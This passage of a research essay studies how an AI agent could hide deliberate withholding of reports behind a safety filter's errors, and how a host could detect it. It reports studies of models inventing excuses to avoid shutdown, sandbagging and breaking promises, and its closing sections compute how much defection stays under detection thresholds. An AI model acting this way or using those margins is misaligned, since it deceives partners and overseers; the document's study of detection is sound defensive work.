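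This worked well in the 2005 tournament, where seven of the nine versions Au and Nau entered finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that each gained points from 19 helper programs. Being slow to retaliate kept the program out of cycles of retaliation, but it also delayed its response when a partner really did change its behavior. Even so, against opponents outside the helper teams, it cooperated while the other player defected in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for tit-for-two-tats.

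A bank that withheld every other report would break the same rule each time the rule applied, and the count of violations would pass four within about ten mornings. The hidden defector almost always follows the rule the next time it applies, which resets the count. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation, and they acknowledge that their program can't distinguish those defections from noise.

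A First World War story inspired Au and Nau's paper. After a sudden salvo, a German infantryman climbed onto his parapet and apologised to the British opposite, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau think the apology was convincing because the German infantry had behaved peacefully until then. A hidden defector would have much the same advantage, since it delivers its report on nine mornings out of ten.

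Mahadew and Shock replace rules and counters with probabilities. Their agents estimate what the partner meant to do, learn how it tends to respond, and plan several rounds ahead. From this they derive the largest number of failures that an agent should put down to noise:

k* = ½ (h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε]), rounded down

Here h is the number of rounds the agent considers, and p is the probability, learned from play, that a partner who meant to cooperate in one round will mean to do so in the next. At ε = 5%, the agents learned a p of 0.954, which gives k* = 2 over five rounds. But noise alone would cause an average of only 0.25 failures in five rounds, and an honest partner would fail twice or more in about 2% of five-round stretches.

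The threshold is so lenient because the test's only alternative is an always hostile partner, who would fail 4.75 times in five rounds on average, so two failures look more like honest noise. This comparison is almost useless for a safety filter. A partner who never means to send a report can't deliver one by accident, so a single delivery in five mornings proves that the partner is not always hostile, and the host would forgive the other four failures.

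In the formula, the learned prior p does little to close the gap, even though the host should come to trust a frequent defector less. If the bank meant to cooperate on only 60% of mornings and the host learned this correctly, k* would still be 2. It falls to 1 only when p drops below about 0.55.

The prior has more effect through the threshold at which cooperation breaks down. According to Mahadew and Shock, this happens when pʰ, the probability that the partner will mean to cooperate throughout the planning window, falls below one half. For a five-round window, that happens when p is below about 0.87. A bank that deliberately withheld 13% of its reports would therefore lose the host's trust. A bank that withheld only 5% would keep it, because pʰ would be 0.77, close to the 0.79 that two of their simulated agents reach when playing each other at 5% noise.

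A stricter test in Mahadew and Shock's appendix helps more. It allows for partners who mean to defect in only some of the five rounds, and it sets the threshold at one failure when noise is 5%. (The appendix also lists a threshold of one for the simpler test at the same values, but the formula gives two.) One failure in five rounds is four times the rate noise would cause, so a partner can still hide some deliberate defection.

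Forgiveness based on inference can also fail when neither agent set out to cheat. Mahadew and Shock ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds between pairs of their agents at each noise level. Both sides cooperated in about 80% of rounds at 5% noise and 60% at 10%, but in only 25% at 15%. The agents could still distinguish an always cooperative partner from an always hostile one almost perfectly. Cooperation broke down because an agent that wrongly concluded its partner had turned hostile retaliated on purpose, and the partner then correctly detected a deliberate defection. Each retaliation lowered the trust that both had learned. Cooperation didn't collapse in this way against a tit-for-tat player, whose behaviour didn't depend on beliefs.

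Agents' starting assumptions and learning speed also affected cooperation. At 15% noise, agents that began by expecting their partner to return cooperation cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 14% for those that began by expecting defection. In a smaller set of trials at 5% noise, agents that updated their beliefs about the partner every 50 rounds cooperated 82% of the time, compared with 17% for those that updated every 5 rounds. Slow learning protects cooperation, but it also lets a partner that has started to cheat continue for longer before the host reacts.

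These simulations favour the host more than a real exchange would in one respect, because the program gives the agents the true noise level. The simulated noise can also turn cooperation into defection or the reverse, so the exact point of collapse may differ for a filter.

A host that adjusts its play to improve its own score faces another kind of exploitation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' long-run scores lie on a fixed line, whatever the partner does. An extortionate player picks a line that favours itself, and the partner's best response is to cooperate fully. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, show that when players sometimes misread each other's moves, the extortioner can no longer guarantee itself a higher score than its partner. It can still ensure that whenever the partner's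 score rises, its own rises by more, though the conditions for this become stricter as these errors become more common. A filter at the host's end, which makes delivered reports look missing, would cause somewhat similar errors.

### What people and language models do

The safest strategies and the most exploitable ones are both forgiving, so it matters which kind people use. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. In the main version, the computer reversed each intended move with a probability of one in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had. The bank and the host are in a similar position.

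In games with errors where the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. An estimated 65% of players used strategies that depended on more than the last round, versus 28% in the games without errors. Few played tit-for-tat. The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, a variant that punishes twice after two defections, and a strategy that permanently stops cooperating only after two or three defections.

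A hidden defector exploits lenient strategies. Yet lenient players did well in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, who conclude that strategic concerns explain this leniency better than kindness does. Both can be true because leniency works well when most defections are accidents or come from partners willing to cooperate again. It hurts the lenient player only if partners learn to take advantage of it.

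*Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2016) gives a different account of how people forgive. Its 108 subjects never saw their partner's move, only a private signal of it that was correct either 90% or 60% of the time. The paper estimates that about 70% of them played some form of generous tit-for-tat, letting some bad signals pass at random instead of always waiting for a second one before punishing. If so, they would be harder to exploit than people who always wait, provided that they punished often enough.

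To measure this, Kayaba and colleagues calculated the retaliation intensity, which is how much less often a player cooperates after a bad signal than after a good one. In generous tit-for-tat it equals 1 − g. The intensity at which a partner gains nothing by defecting is

w = c / [d(2p − 1)(1 + c)]

where c is the cost of cooperating, 1 + c is the benefit to the partner, d is the chance of another round, and p is here the accuracy of the signal. The less accurate the signal, the harder players have to retaliate, because defecting changes what the partner sees less often. With the experiment's values, the formula requires an intensity of 0.235 for accurate signals and 0.94 for inaccurate ones.

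The subjects instead retaliated less when the signals were less accurate. Their average intensity was 0.508 with accurate signals, more than twice what they needed, and 0.165 with inaccurate ones. In the inaccurate condition, a partner would have earned the most by defecting in every round. Subjects cooperated in 36% of their choices in that condition, compared with 67% in the accurate one. Almost no subject retaliated substantially more when the signals were worse.

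This is a problem for a human manager deciding how to respond to missing reports, because people seem to be most lenient with their partners when the cause of a failure is hardest to see, which is also when a hidden defector has the best cover. A filter is easier to deal with than these signals in one way, because a withheld report never looks like a delivered one. At the payoffs in the bank's example, raising the filter's error rate from 5% to 20% increases the retaliation the host needs only from 0.67 to 0.70.

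The evidence for language models is thinner. Willis and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4o to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and let these compete in populations of 12 players. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced a player chosen at random, with higher scorers more likely to be copied, until only one attitude was left. Noise usually helped the aggressive strategies. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers and Claude had criticised and rewritten its strategies, the aggressive ones won in 16% of populations without noise and 37% with it. For ChatGPT-4o under the same conditions, the figures were 19% and 28%. There were exceptions, including one set-up that started with mostly aggressive players, where noise lowered their share of victories from 66% to 59%.

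Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression, because a player who sees a defection after a long run of cooperation can't be sure it was deliberate, and so has less reason to retaliate. They didn't test this explanation, and their results fit another at least as well, which is that aggressive strategies may have spread because their rivals forgave too little. Under two of the three ways of prompting Claude, cooperative strategies scored nearly 3 points a round against each other without noise and only about 2 with it, which suggests that they spent many rounds punishing each other for accidents. Aggressive strategies still scored worse than the others in noisy matches, but by less than in matches without noise. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might write quite different strategies.

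## False claims that an error was to blame, in people and AI agents

The strategies above respond only to whether a report arrives. But the bank's agent can also tell the host that the filter blocked the day's report. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who published the standard theory in 1982, showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides' interests are close enough. Their interests diverge over excuses, because the bank wants forgiveness whether the filter or its own agent was responsible. Based on interests alone, the agent would send the same message either way.

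### What an unverified excuse is worth

A note blaming the filter is evidence of a real block only if the agent is less likely to send it after deliberately withholding a report than after a real block. Let a be the share of real blocks after which agents send such a note, and b the share of deliberate failures after which they do. Receiving the note then multiplies the odds that the failure was deliberate by b/a.

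In the earlier example, 10,000 mornings brought 47.5 deliberate failures and 500 real blocks, so a missing report had about a 9% chance of being deliberate. Now suppose that every agent tells the host about every real block, but the hidden defectors falsely claim a block for only half of their deliberate failures. The host receives 500 true excuses and about 24 false ones, so an excuse lowers the chance that a missing report was deliberate to 4.5%. A missing report with no excuse is certain to be deliberate, because agents always give an excuse when a block is real.

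A defector that notices this will start lying every time, since staying silent would reveal its defection. Then b equals a, and the host is back at 9%. Excuses stay informative only if something discourages lying. A person may dislike lying, and training may give an AI agent a similar reluctance. The agent may also be deterred by the chance that the host will later learn the truth, for instance by checking the filter's records.

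A host that accepts every excuse lets the agent defect without penalty. With 5% filters on both sides, the bank could withhold every report, blame the filter each morning, and average 4.80 points instead of the 2.95 it would earn honestly. The host would average 0.05. If the agent always offers an excuse, a host that accepts only some excuses, at random, is in effect playing generous tit-for-tat. Under the earlier limit on generosity, it would have to reject about two thirds of all excuses, including true ones. If it rejects them all, it is playing tit-for-tat again, with the same endless retaliation.

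### When people say they meant to cooperate

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on how people handle this problem. At the University of Nottingham, 312 people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Each intended move had a known one-in-eight chance of being switched to its opposite. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8, and when it ended the players got new partners. Players learned whether an error had changed their own move, but saw only the final version of their partner's.

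About half of the participants also had to send a message with every move, either "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A was the cooperative choice. Errors never affected the messages. So when a player chose A and said so, but an error changed the move to B, the partner saw a defection and the message "I chose A". The partner saw the same thing when a player defected on purpose and lied.

In both versions of the experiment, a player who cooperated lost 2 points. The partner gained 4 points in the high-return version and 3 in the low-return version.

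Messages matched the player's intended move 78% of the time in the high-return version and 68% in the low-return version. Nearly all the lies were defections that the player described as cooperation. Players who defected on purpose lied about it roughly 40% of the time in both versions. Most of the excuses for defecting were still false. Of the defections with a cooperative message, only 24% were real accidents in the high-return version and 8% in the low-return version.

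Players can send some honest messages even when most of their excuses are false. In the low-return version, players honestly tried to cooperate in 20% of their moves, and errors turned an eighth of these, or 2.5% of all moves, into apparent defections. In about 32% of moves, they defected and claimed to have cooperated, and seven eighths of these, or 28% of all moves, were carried out as intended. Accidents therefore made up 2.5 of every 30.5 apparent defections that players claimed were attempts to cooperate, or about 8%.

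The reliability of an excuse thus depends on how often people defect as well as how often they lie. Excuses that blame a safety filter could be much more reliable than those in Nottingham. In the bank's example, 91% of them are true even if the hidden defectors always lie. The host would therefore have good reason to accept these excuses, which benefits a hidden defector that defects rarely.

The next table shows how often players in the message treatments cooperated, and said so, depending on how their partner had behaved in the previous two rounds.

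| Partner's last two rounds | High returns | Low returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected but claimed to have cooperated | 52% | 31% |
| Cooperated, then defected and admitted it | 29% | 14% |
| Defected twice, claiming both times to have cooperated | 16% | 7% |

After a cooperative round, players forgave a defection more often if their partner made an excuse, claiming to have cooperated, than if the partner admitted defecting. The difference was 23 percentage points with high returns and 17 with low returns. A second excuse in a row seldom worked. This pattern resembles a conditional form of tit-for-two-tats. Arechar and colleagues estimated that the most common strategy in the high-return version was to punish an admitted defection at once but wait for a second one if the partner claimed to have cooperated.

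Allowing messages raised cooperation only in the high-return version, where the share of players who tried to cooperate in the first round rose from 47% to 60% and cooperation over all rounds rose from 33% to 44%. In the low-return version, first-round cooperation fell from 39% to 28% and overall cooperation from 25% to 21%, though neither fall was statistically significant at the 5% level.

Arechar and colleagues suggest that "I meant to cooperate" wasn't credible with low returns because players had too little to gain from cooperating. Kayaba and colleagues' formula for the retaliation needed to deter defection supports this. With high returns, a player would have to cooperate 76 percentage points less often after a defection than after cooperation. With low returns the figure is 102 points, more than the possible maximum of 100, so no strategy based only on the previous round could make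 cooperation worthwhile.

Actual players cooperated 71% of the time after a partner cooperated honestly, and 33% of the time after a partner defected and offered an excuse. Even with high returns, this 38-point difference was much too small to make defecting and lying about it unprofitable over a single round. Players made up part of the shortfall by considering earlier rounds and punishing partners who repeatedly made excuses.

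#### Who gained from lying

With low returns, players who always defected and always claimed to have cooperated earned the most, averaging 0.39 points a round, while those who always defected and admitted it averaged 0.26. With high returns, the liars averaged 0.99 points and the honest defectors 0.80. Players who used cooperative strategies averaged 0.91, although in simulations of the estimated strategies they earned slightly more than the liars.

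Despite these rewards, honest defection was far more common. An estimated 41% of players always defected and admitted it in the low-return version, compared with 20% who always defected and lied. With high returns, the shares were 22% and 6%. Arechar and colleagues think the honest defectors may have been uncomfortable with lying, or may never have discovered how much it could earn them. But an AI agent rewarded in training for the bank's results may well learn that excuses work, and it may not be reluctant to use them.

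However, people who believed excuses were not simply naive. *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, compares players who always opened with honest cooperation with players who had no such fixed opening. It separates cases where a partner's opening defection was a real accident from cases where the partner had lied. In the high-return version of the game, the consistent cooperators earned 1.28 points a round after an accident, against 0.98 for the others, and 0.19 after a lie, against 0.37. Over both kinds of case the averages were 0.60 and 0.59, so the consistent cooperators gained about as much with unlucky partners as they lost to liars. The comparison includes only 53 games for the consistent cooperators. Both versions of the paper report the same rates of lying and of real accidents, but their estimates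 of the share of players using each strategy differ a good deal, so those estimates are rough.

Knowing a partner's actual intentions helped cooperation more than hearing claims about them. In an earlier experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, which Arechar and colleagues use for comparison, players saw both what their partner had meant to do and what happened. Most responded to the intention and ignored the outcome. Cooperation rose even at the low returns where messages didn't help.

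The messages differed from a filter excuse in several important ways. Players chose them before knowing whether an error would occur, whereas the bank's agent learns of a block first and can then decide what to say about it. Players had to send a message, so the experiment can't show whether silence would have looked suspicious. Errors could also turn a defection into cooperation, which a filter hardly ever does. One move in eight went wrong, a higher error rate than almost any of the filters described earlier would produce. If errors had been rarer and players had lied just as much, even fewer of the excuses would have been true.

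### Letting a random device take the blame

A person can also let others blame an error without claiming that one happened. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published experiments on what they called moral wiggle room. One player could either take $6 and leave a partner $1, or give them both $5. When the partner would know who had made the choice, about a quarter of players took the selfish option. In another version, a computer could interrupt at a random moment and choose at random, and the partner saw only the result. Of the players who chose before the computer did, slightly more than half took the selfish option.

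The partners couldn't retaliate in either version, so the players weren't trying to avoid punishment. They seem to have wanted to be selfish without looking selfish, or without feeling selfish. A player could also wait until the computer took over. This resembles a self-triggered block, because the interruption is real but the player invited it. Each version included a few dozen choices at most, and each person chose only once. The experiments show that people use cover when they have it, but not how they would ration selfish choices over a long relationship.

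A 2009 experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim came closer to this. Players divided 20 dollars with a partner, and with a known probability the computer overrode the player's choice, often giving the partner a known low amount. The partner couldn't tell whether the player or the computer had chosen the split. As overrides became more likely, more players gave exactly that low amount, and fewer divided the money equally. When the experimenters raised the low amount from nothing to 1 dollar, selfish players tended to give 1 dollar too, so that their choice could still pass for the computer's.

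This suggests that the bank and the host should check which reports go missing as well as how many. An agent that behaved like Andreoni and Bernheim's players would withhold the kinds of reports that the filter tends to block. On a morning when a block would look odd, it would send the report even if it preferred not to.

### Broken announcements between AI agents

Research on AI agents has mostly studied a related lie, in which an agent announces one move and makes another. When Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group in repeated games, only some models acted on other agents' announcements.

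Shi and colleagues put one Llama-4-Maverick agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents to play the restaurant game, in which the players share the bill. When the GPT agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it too, but the GPT agents then ordered the expensive one. Llama averaged 0.82 points a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Llama did worse in a group with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, averaging 0.02 points while the Claude agents averaged 2.62.

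Llama did no better when it spoke last, after hearing every other agent's announcement. It averaged 0.23 points among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps opened in the first round and lasted for all ten, although every agent saw the actual orders after each round. Llama's position was like that of a host that accepts every excuse, except that Llama had better evidence, since each lie was revealed within minutes.

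Exposure did change what some of the other agents said. When one GPT agent joined a group of Claude agents, or the reverse, almost 90% of agents announced the cheap dish in the first round and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they had all given up this lie, which no longer fooled anyone, and were announcing the expensive dish truthfully. Their average ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they didn't become more cooperative. They kept ordering the expensive dish and still earned 2 points a round.

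This pattern wasn't universal. In groups made up only of GPT-5.2 agents, at least 90% of announcements in the restaurant game were false in every round. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice for the group, the same model broke its word 10% of the time in the first round and more than a third of the time in some later rounds, apparently because it had learned that others would volunteer. A false excuse about a filter would be harder to expose than any of these lies because the host never sees what the bank's agent meant to do. The host therefore gets no evidence that would push the agent towards honesty.

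The instructions explain some of the dishonesty. Shi and colleagues told every agent to decide strategically to maximize its own outcome, and to plan in private what it would do and what it would say. An agent could reasonably take this as permission to bluff. The games also had no execution errors that an agent could blame for breaking its word.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on single-round games, tested more models, nine in all, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. They played in groups of three to five. Each model learned what every player, including itself, had publicly promised, and then chose its move in private. The experimenters posed each situation five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models broke their promise in 56.6% of situations. In games with only two possible moves,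 they took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking it.

The experimenters then had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and rate how clearly it acknowledged each breach. The scale ran from not mentioning the promise to discussing that nobody would see the choice. Most of the models usually broke promises without showing in their reasoning that they knew it. The paper concludes that this looks more like unreflective pursuit of points than deliberate deception.

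Part of this has a simpler explanation. The experimenters assigned the promises, so the models broke promises they hadn't made and might not have treated as their own. With only a single round, the models also couldn't be punished for breaking a promise or build a reputation.

Still, the contrast with the repeated games matters for anyone looking for evidence of intent in an agent's notes. The agents that lied most in those games usually stated the lie in the private plan that the experimenters had asked for. The models in the single-round games weren't asked for a plan, and they mostly left the promise out of their reasoning.

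### How AI agents explain a failure

An informal test of GPT-5 bears most directly on excuses made after the act. The model played Alex, an AI team leader at an invented analytics firm. Alex had wrongly cleared a warning that would have prevented a failure, and learned this from data that nobody else could see. It then had to explain what happened to a reviewer. An honest account might lead the firm to shut Alex down or reduce its role, and the instructions made clear that the reviewer would accept whatever Alex wrote without checking.

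GPT-5 gave a deceptive account in 56% of runs when the reviewer was a human and in 94% when the reviewer was another AI system. In a further version, an AI system always reviewed the account, but a director who took no part in the review told Alex about the process. GPT-5 deceived the reviewer in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI system and in 29 of 50 when the director was human, so the difference didn't depend only on who read the account.

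With a human reviewer, GPT-5 at most left out the warning or described the failure as something that happened automatically. With an AI reviewer, about half of the deceptive accounts contained inventions, such as a review by unnamed people or a company policy that didn't exist. Like a false claim about a filter, these inventions blame the failure on something other than the agent's decision.

If the result holds more widely, it is bad for the host, whose partner is an AI agent reporting to another AI agent. But the result comes from one model in two similar scenarios, and another AI model judged most of the transcripts. Attempts to repeat it with newer models failed because the models too often recognised that they were being tested, while an older Claude model lied in nearly every run regardless of who the reviewer was. Alex's original failure was also a mistake, not a defection, so the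 test shows that GPT-5 will invent an excuse to protect itself, but not that it will fail on purpose because an excuse is available.

In other tests, models have failed on purpose. In 2024, Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high score on an arithmetic test would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. It then got questions wrong that it could have answered. In the same series of tests, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes acted covertly against its developers' wishes, and when the testers questioned it afterwards, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers. Both models are now old, and in many of the tests the experimenters had told the model to pursue a particular goal at all costs, which makes deception more likely than in ordinary work.

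In the research on failed tools, by contrast, agents usually admitted that a tool had denied them access. The two findings are compatible, because an agent that reports a denied request has nothing to hide, whereas Alex had made the mistake itself and stood to lose by saying so. How often an agent lies about the causes of failures probably depends heavily on how much it stands to lose by telling the truth. A single measure of a model's honesty would therefore be of little use to the host, which needs to know how the bank's agent behaves when an honest answer would harm the bank.

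Partners can also mistake a real fault for sabotage. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers share a group chat. Twelve agents were building a computer game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 had to slip a reference to an egg into the computer game without the others noticing. The agents could call meetings and vote a suspect out for the day.

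GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems kept it quiet on the first day, and the other agents became suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 said it had found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. All the other agents voted with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised. Tekofsky also reports that the more capable agents sometimes mistook older models' clumsiness for sabotage.

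This was an informal game, and the organisers had told the agents to expect saboteurs, so it can't show how suspicious AI agents normally are. But it is a clear example of the harm distrust can do, because GPT-5 had a genuine technical excuse and the other agents still excluded it, on evidence that one of them had more or less made up. A host whose agent had learned to expect cheating could treat an honest bank with a faulty filter the same way.

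Claude Sonnet 4.6 rolled a 1 in the game, which required it to sabotage the project, but it refused. It said its reasons were ethical, though Tekofsky thinks it was really worried that the others might vote it out and stop it from working on the game. If so, it gave a more respectable reason than the true one. Its motive is hard to establish from a single case, and it later played the saboteur without objecting.

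### An experiment that would test it directly

No published experiment appears to have given AI agents a safety filter that makes mistakes and measured whether they use its mistakes as cover for deliberate defection. Each of the studies above includes part of such an experiment, and combining the parts would need no new technology.

Two AI agents would exchange reports over many rounds, with the payoffs of the bank and the host. In the simplest version, the experimenters would randomly choose before the game which 5% of rounds the filter would block, and tell both agents the rate but not the rounds. Whenever the bank's agent sends nothing, the experimenters can check whether the filter would have let a report through, so they can easily measure the deliberate rate δ, which the host has to infer from the total number of failures. If an agent withholds 5% of the reports that would pass, 60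 unblocked rounds give a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

A lottery can't show whether agents provoke blocks on purpose, because the wording of a report doesn't affect whether it is blocked. In a second version, the experimenters would replace the lottery with a real classifier, after measuring its false-positive rate on a fixed set of harmless reports. The agent would save a draft before deciding what to send. If it withheld the report, the experimenters could run the draft through the classifier to see whether it would have passed. If the classifier blocked the report, they could compare it with the draft to see whether the agent had added anything likely to trigger the block.

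After each failure, the bank's agent could write to the host or say nothing. Because the experimenters know the true cause, they could calculate how often the agent blames the filter after a real block (a in the earlier calculation) and after a deliberate failure (b). They should record the agent's private reasoning but not ask it for a plan, since the games of Shi and colleagues suggest that asking for one affects what the agent writes down.

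The controlled comparison described earlier varied the agent's motive and whether the host could see the cause of a failure. If the experimenters controlled the filter's rate, they could make further changes. The table lists the expected effect of each one on an agent that uses the filter as cover.

| Change to the experiment | Expected effect on an agent using the filter as cover |
|---|---|
| The host sees the true cause of every failure | It withholds less and stops making false claims |
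| Withholding a report no longer gains anything | It withholds less |
| The gain from withholding doubles | It withholds more, or takes greater risks of discovery |
| The filter's error rate falls from 5% to 0.05% | It withholds less, because few failures now have an innocent explanation |
| A human replaces the host's agent | It may make fewer false claims, if GPT-5's behaviour is typical |

Changing the filter's error rate would be the most telling test, because an over-cautious agent has no reason to hold back fewer reports when the filter becomes more accurate. If an agent deliberately held back more reports when the error rate rose and fewer when it fell, while the reports and payoffs stayed the same, the pattern would be hard to explain unless the agent was using the errors as cover. To separate this from the effects of a general change in mood or wording, the experimenters could state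 a false error rate in some games and see whether the agent follows the stated rate or the one it experiences.

The instructions need as much care as the payoffs. An agent told to maximize its score may treat withholding as part of the game, and one told to be honest may simply obey. A fairer test would give the bank's agent an ordinary job description that includes both sharing reports and protecting the bank's reputation, without pointing out the conflict. This would also make the setting look less like a test, though the trouble with newer models in the GPT-5 experiment suggests that some would still recognize it as one.

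Finally, a model that behaves well at first might not continue to do so. Most of the evidence above comes from models that had never been in the situation before, while an agent in commercial use may get further training on its results. A last version of the experiment would train copies of the same model on the bank's payoffs over thousands of rounds. The host would see the cause of each failure for some copies but not for others. If only the copies whose causes were hidden learned to withhold reports, hiding the cause would be responsible.

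## Detecting more failures than the filter would cause

Outside a laboratory, the host can't check whether the filter would have passed a missing report. But it can count the missing reports and compare the total with the number the filter alone would be expected to block. Suppose for now that the host knows the filter's exact false-positive rate for the bank's reports, and that a block one morning doesn't change the chance of a block the next.

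### Counting up to a fixed date

The simplest test covers a number of mornings, n, that the host chooses in advance. If the bank's agent always tries to cooperate, the number of missing reports follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance of exactly k missing reports is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The host picks a cut-off and suspects the bank if the number of failures reaches it. The test is one-sided because only extra failures are suspicious. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that an honest bank reaches the cut-off through bad luck. Its power is the chance that a bank cheating at a given rate reaches it.

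For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, which are common choices, the host needs about this many mornings:

n ≈ [(1.645√(ε(1 − ε)) + 0.842√(q(1 − q))) / (q − ε)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances, in standard deviations, that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With ε at 5%, the hidden defector's failure rate q is 9.75%, and the formula gives 164 mornings, or about eight months. The formula treats the number of missing reports as continuous. An exact calculation, which counts whole reports, requires 184 mornings and a cut-off of 15 missing reports.

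| Deliberate rate δ | Failure rate q | Mornings needed | At 20 mornings a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | About 50 | 2.5 months |
| 5% | 9.75% | 164 | 8 months |
| 2% | 6.9% | About 900 | Nearly 4 years |
| 1% | 5.95% | About 3,450 | 14 years |

An agent that cheats a fifth as often therefore takes about 21 times as long to detect. Detection also depends on how often the filter blocks honest reports. If it blocked 20% of them, the host would need about 650 mornings to detect a deliberate failure rate of 5%. If it blocked only 0.05%, the host could treat a single missing report in 32 mornings as grounds for suspicion.

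In eight months, the hidden defector withholds only about eight reports. Reacting to each failure as it happens may do more harm than tolerating the defector for that long. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) tested people in a game where random shocks changed each player's payoff. Players couldn't see their partner's move, so a player with a poor result couldn't tell whether the partner had defected or luck had been bad. People cooperated less than in a version without shocks. More of them always defected, and those who did respond to their partner mostly played a strategy that stops cooperating for good at the first suspected defection.

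Evans and Sesmero suggest two reasons: players feared missing a defection, and they expected their own defections to go unnoticed. The experiment can't show how much each reason mattered, but the second is also why a faulty filter tempts the bank to defect. A host that commits to counting failures can keep cooperating while it counts, and a bank that knows about the count has less reason to expect its defections to go unnoticed.

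### Deciding as the reports arrive

The host can't repeat the 5% test every morning until it gives an alarm, because each repeat is another chance to flag an honest bank by accident. Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with a sequential test, which updates a score after each observation and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way.

In the bank's example, a missing report is 1.95 times as likely from the hidden defector as from an honest agent (9.75% against 5%). A report that arrives is 0.95 times as likely (90.25% against 95%). Wald's test multiplies these ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. When the logarithms are rescaled, each missing report adds 13 points to the bank's score and each report that arrives subtracts 1. The host accuses the bank when the score reaches about 54 and clears it when the score falls to about −30. The chosen error rates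 determine these limits. A score of 54 corresponds to a combined ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and a score of −30 to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

By Wald's formula, the test takes an average of 101 mornings if the bank is a hidden defector and 87 if it is honest, compared with 164 for the fixed count. The true averages are a little higher, because a missing report can push the score well past the upper limit. The test is much weaker against an agent that cheats less than the host expects. If the bank withholds 2.2% of the reports that would pass, its score doesn't drift, and the host accuses it only about a third of the time.

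An agent can also behave well until the host has cleared it and cheat afterwards. Continuing to add up the same score wouldn't help much, because an honest bank loses 0.3 points a morning on average. After 500 honest mornings, the score would be about −150. The hidden defector gains only 0.365 points a morning, so it would need another 560 mornings to reach 54.

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero, so earlier good behaviour can't offset later failures. The test also never ends by finding the bank honest, so it will eventually give a false alarm. With the alarm at 54 points, an honest bank sets it off about once in 1,060 mornings, or a little over four years. An agent that starts withholding 5% of its reports sets it off after about 110 mornings on average, however long it behaved well before. One that withholds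 1% sets it off about once in 510 mornings, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck.

The people who guard plutonium face the same choice of tests. They compare the amount a plant should hold with the amount they measure, and look for losses too large for measurement error to explain. *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* (2013) contrasts "period-driven" tests, which decide at fixed dates, with "data-driven" ones, which decide after each new measurement whether to raise an alarm or continue. *Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Cobb, 1981) had already recommended sequential tests for plants that take frequent measurements. According to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, no test is both the most sensitive and the fastest, so inspectors have to compare tests on particular patterns of loss. The host should likewise expect a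 cumulative-sum test to catch a sudden change early, and a count over several years to be better at finding a small, steady excess.

All these figures would be worse if blocks came in clusters. For example, if the filter usually blocked three mornings in a row, the count from an honest bank would vary about 1.7 times as much, and five blocks in a row would alone set off the cumulative-sum alarm. The host could reduce the problem by counting each unbroken run of failures as one, but an agent could then withhold several reports in a row and have them count as a single failure.

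### How much can stay hidden

Since small deliberate rates take so long to detect, a careful agent might ask how much it can withhold without standing out. The number of blocks from an honest bank has a standard deviation of √(nε(1 − ε)), so a cut-off with a 5% false-alarm rate lies this far above the expected count:

margin = 1.645√(nε(1 − ε))

With ε at 5%, the margin is about 0.36√n, so it grows more slowly than the number of reports. The table shows how many reports an agent could withhold before its expected failures reached the cut-off. The last column assumes the host keeps cooperating, so each withheld report gains the bank 1.95 points on average.

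| Reports due | Expected blocks | Margin | Deliberate rate that fills it | Gain over honest play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 11 | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 36 | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 113 | 0.12% | 0.07% |

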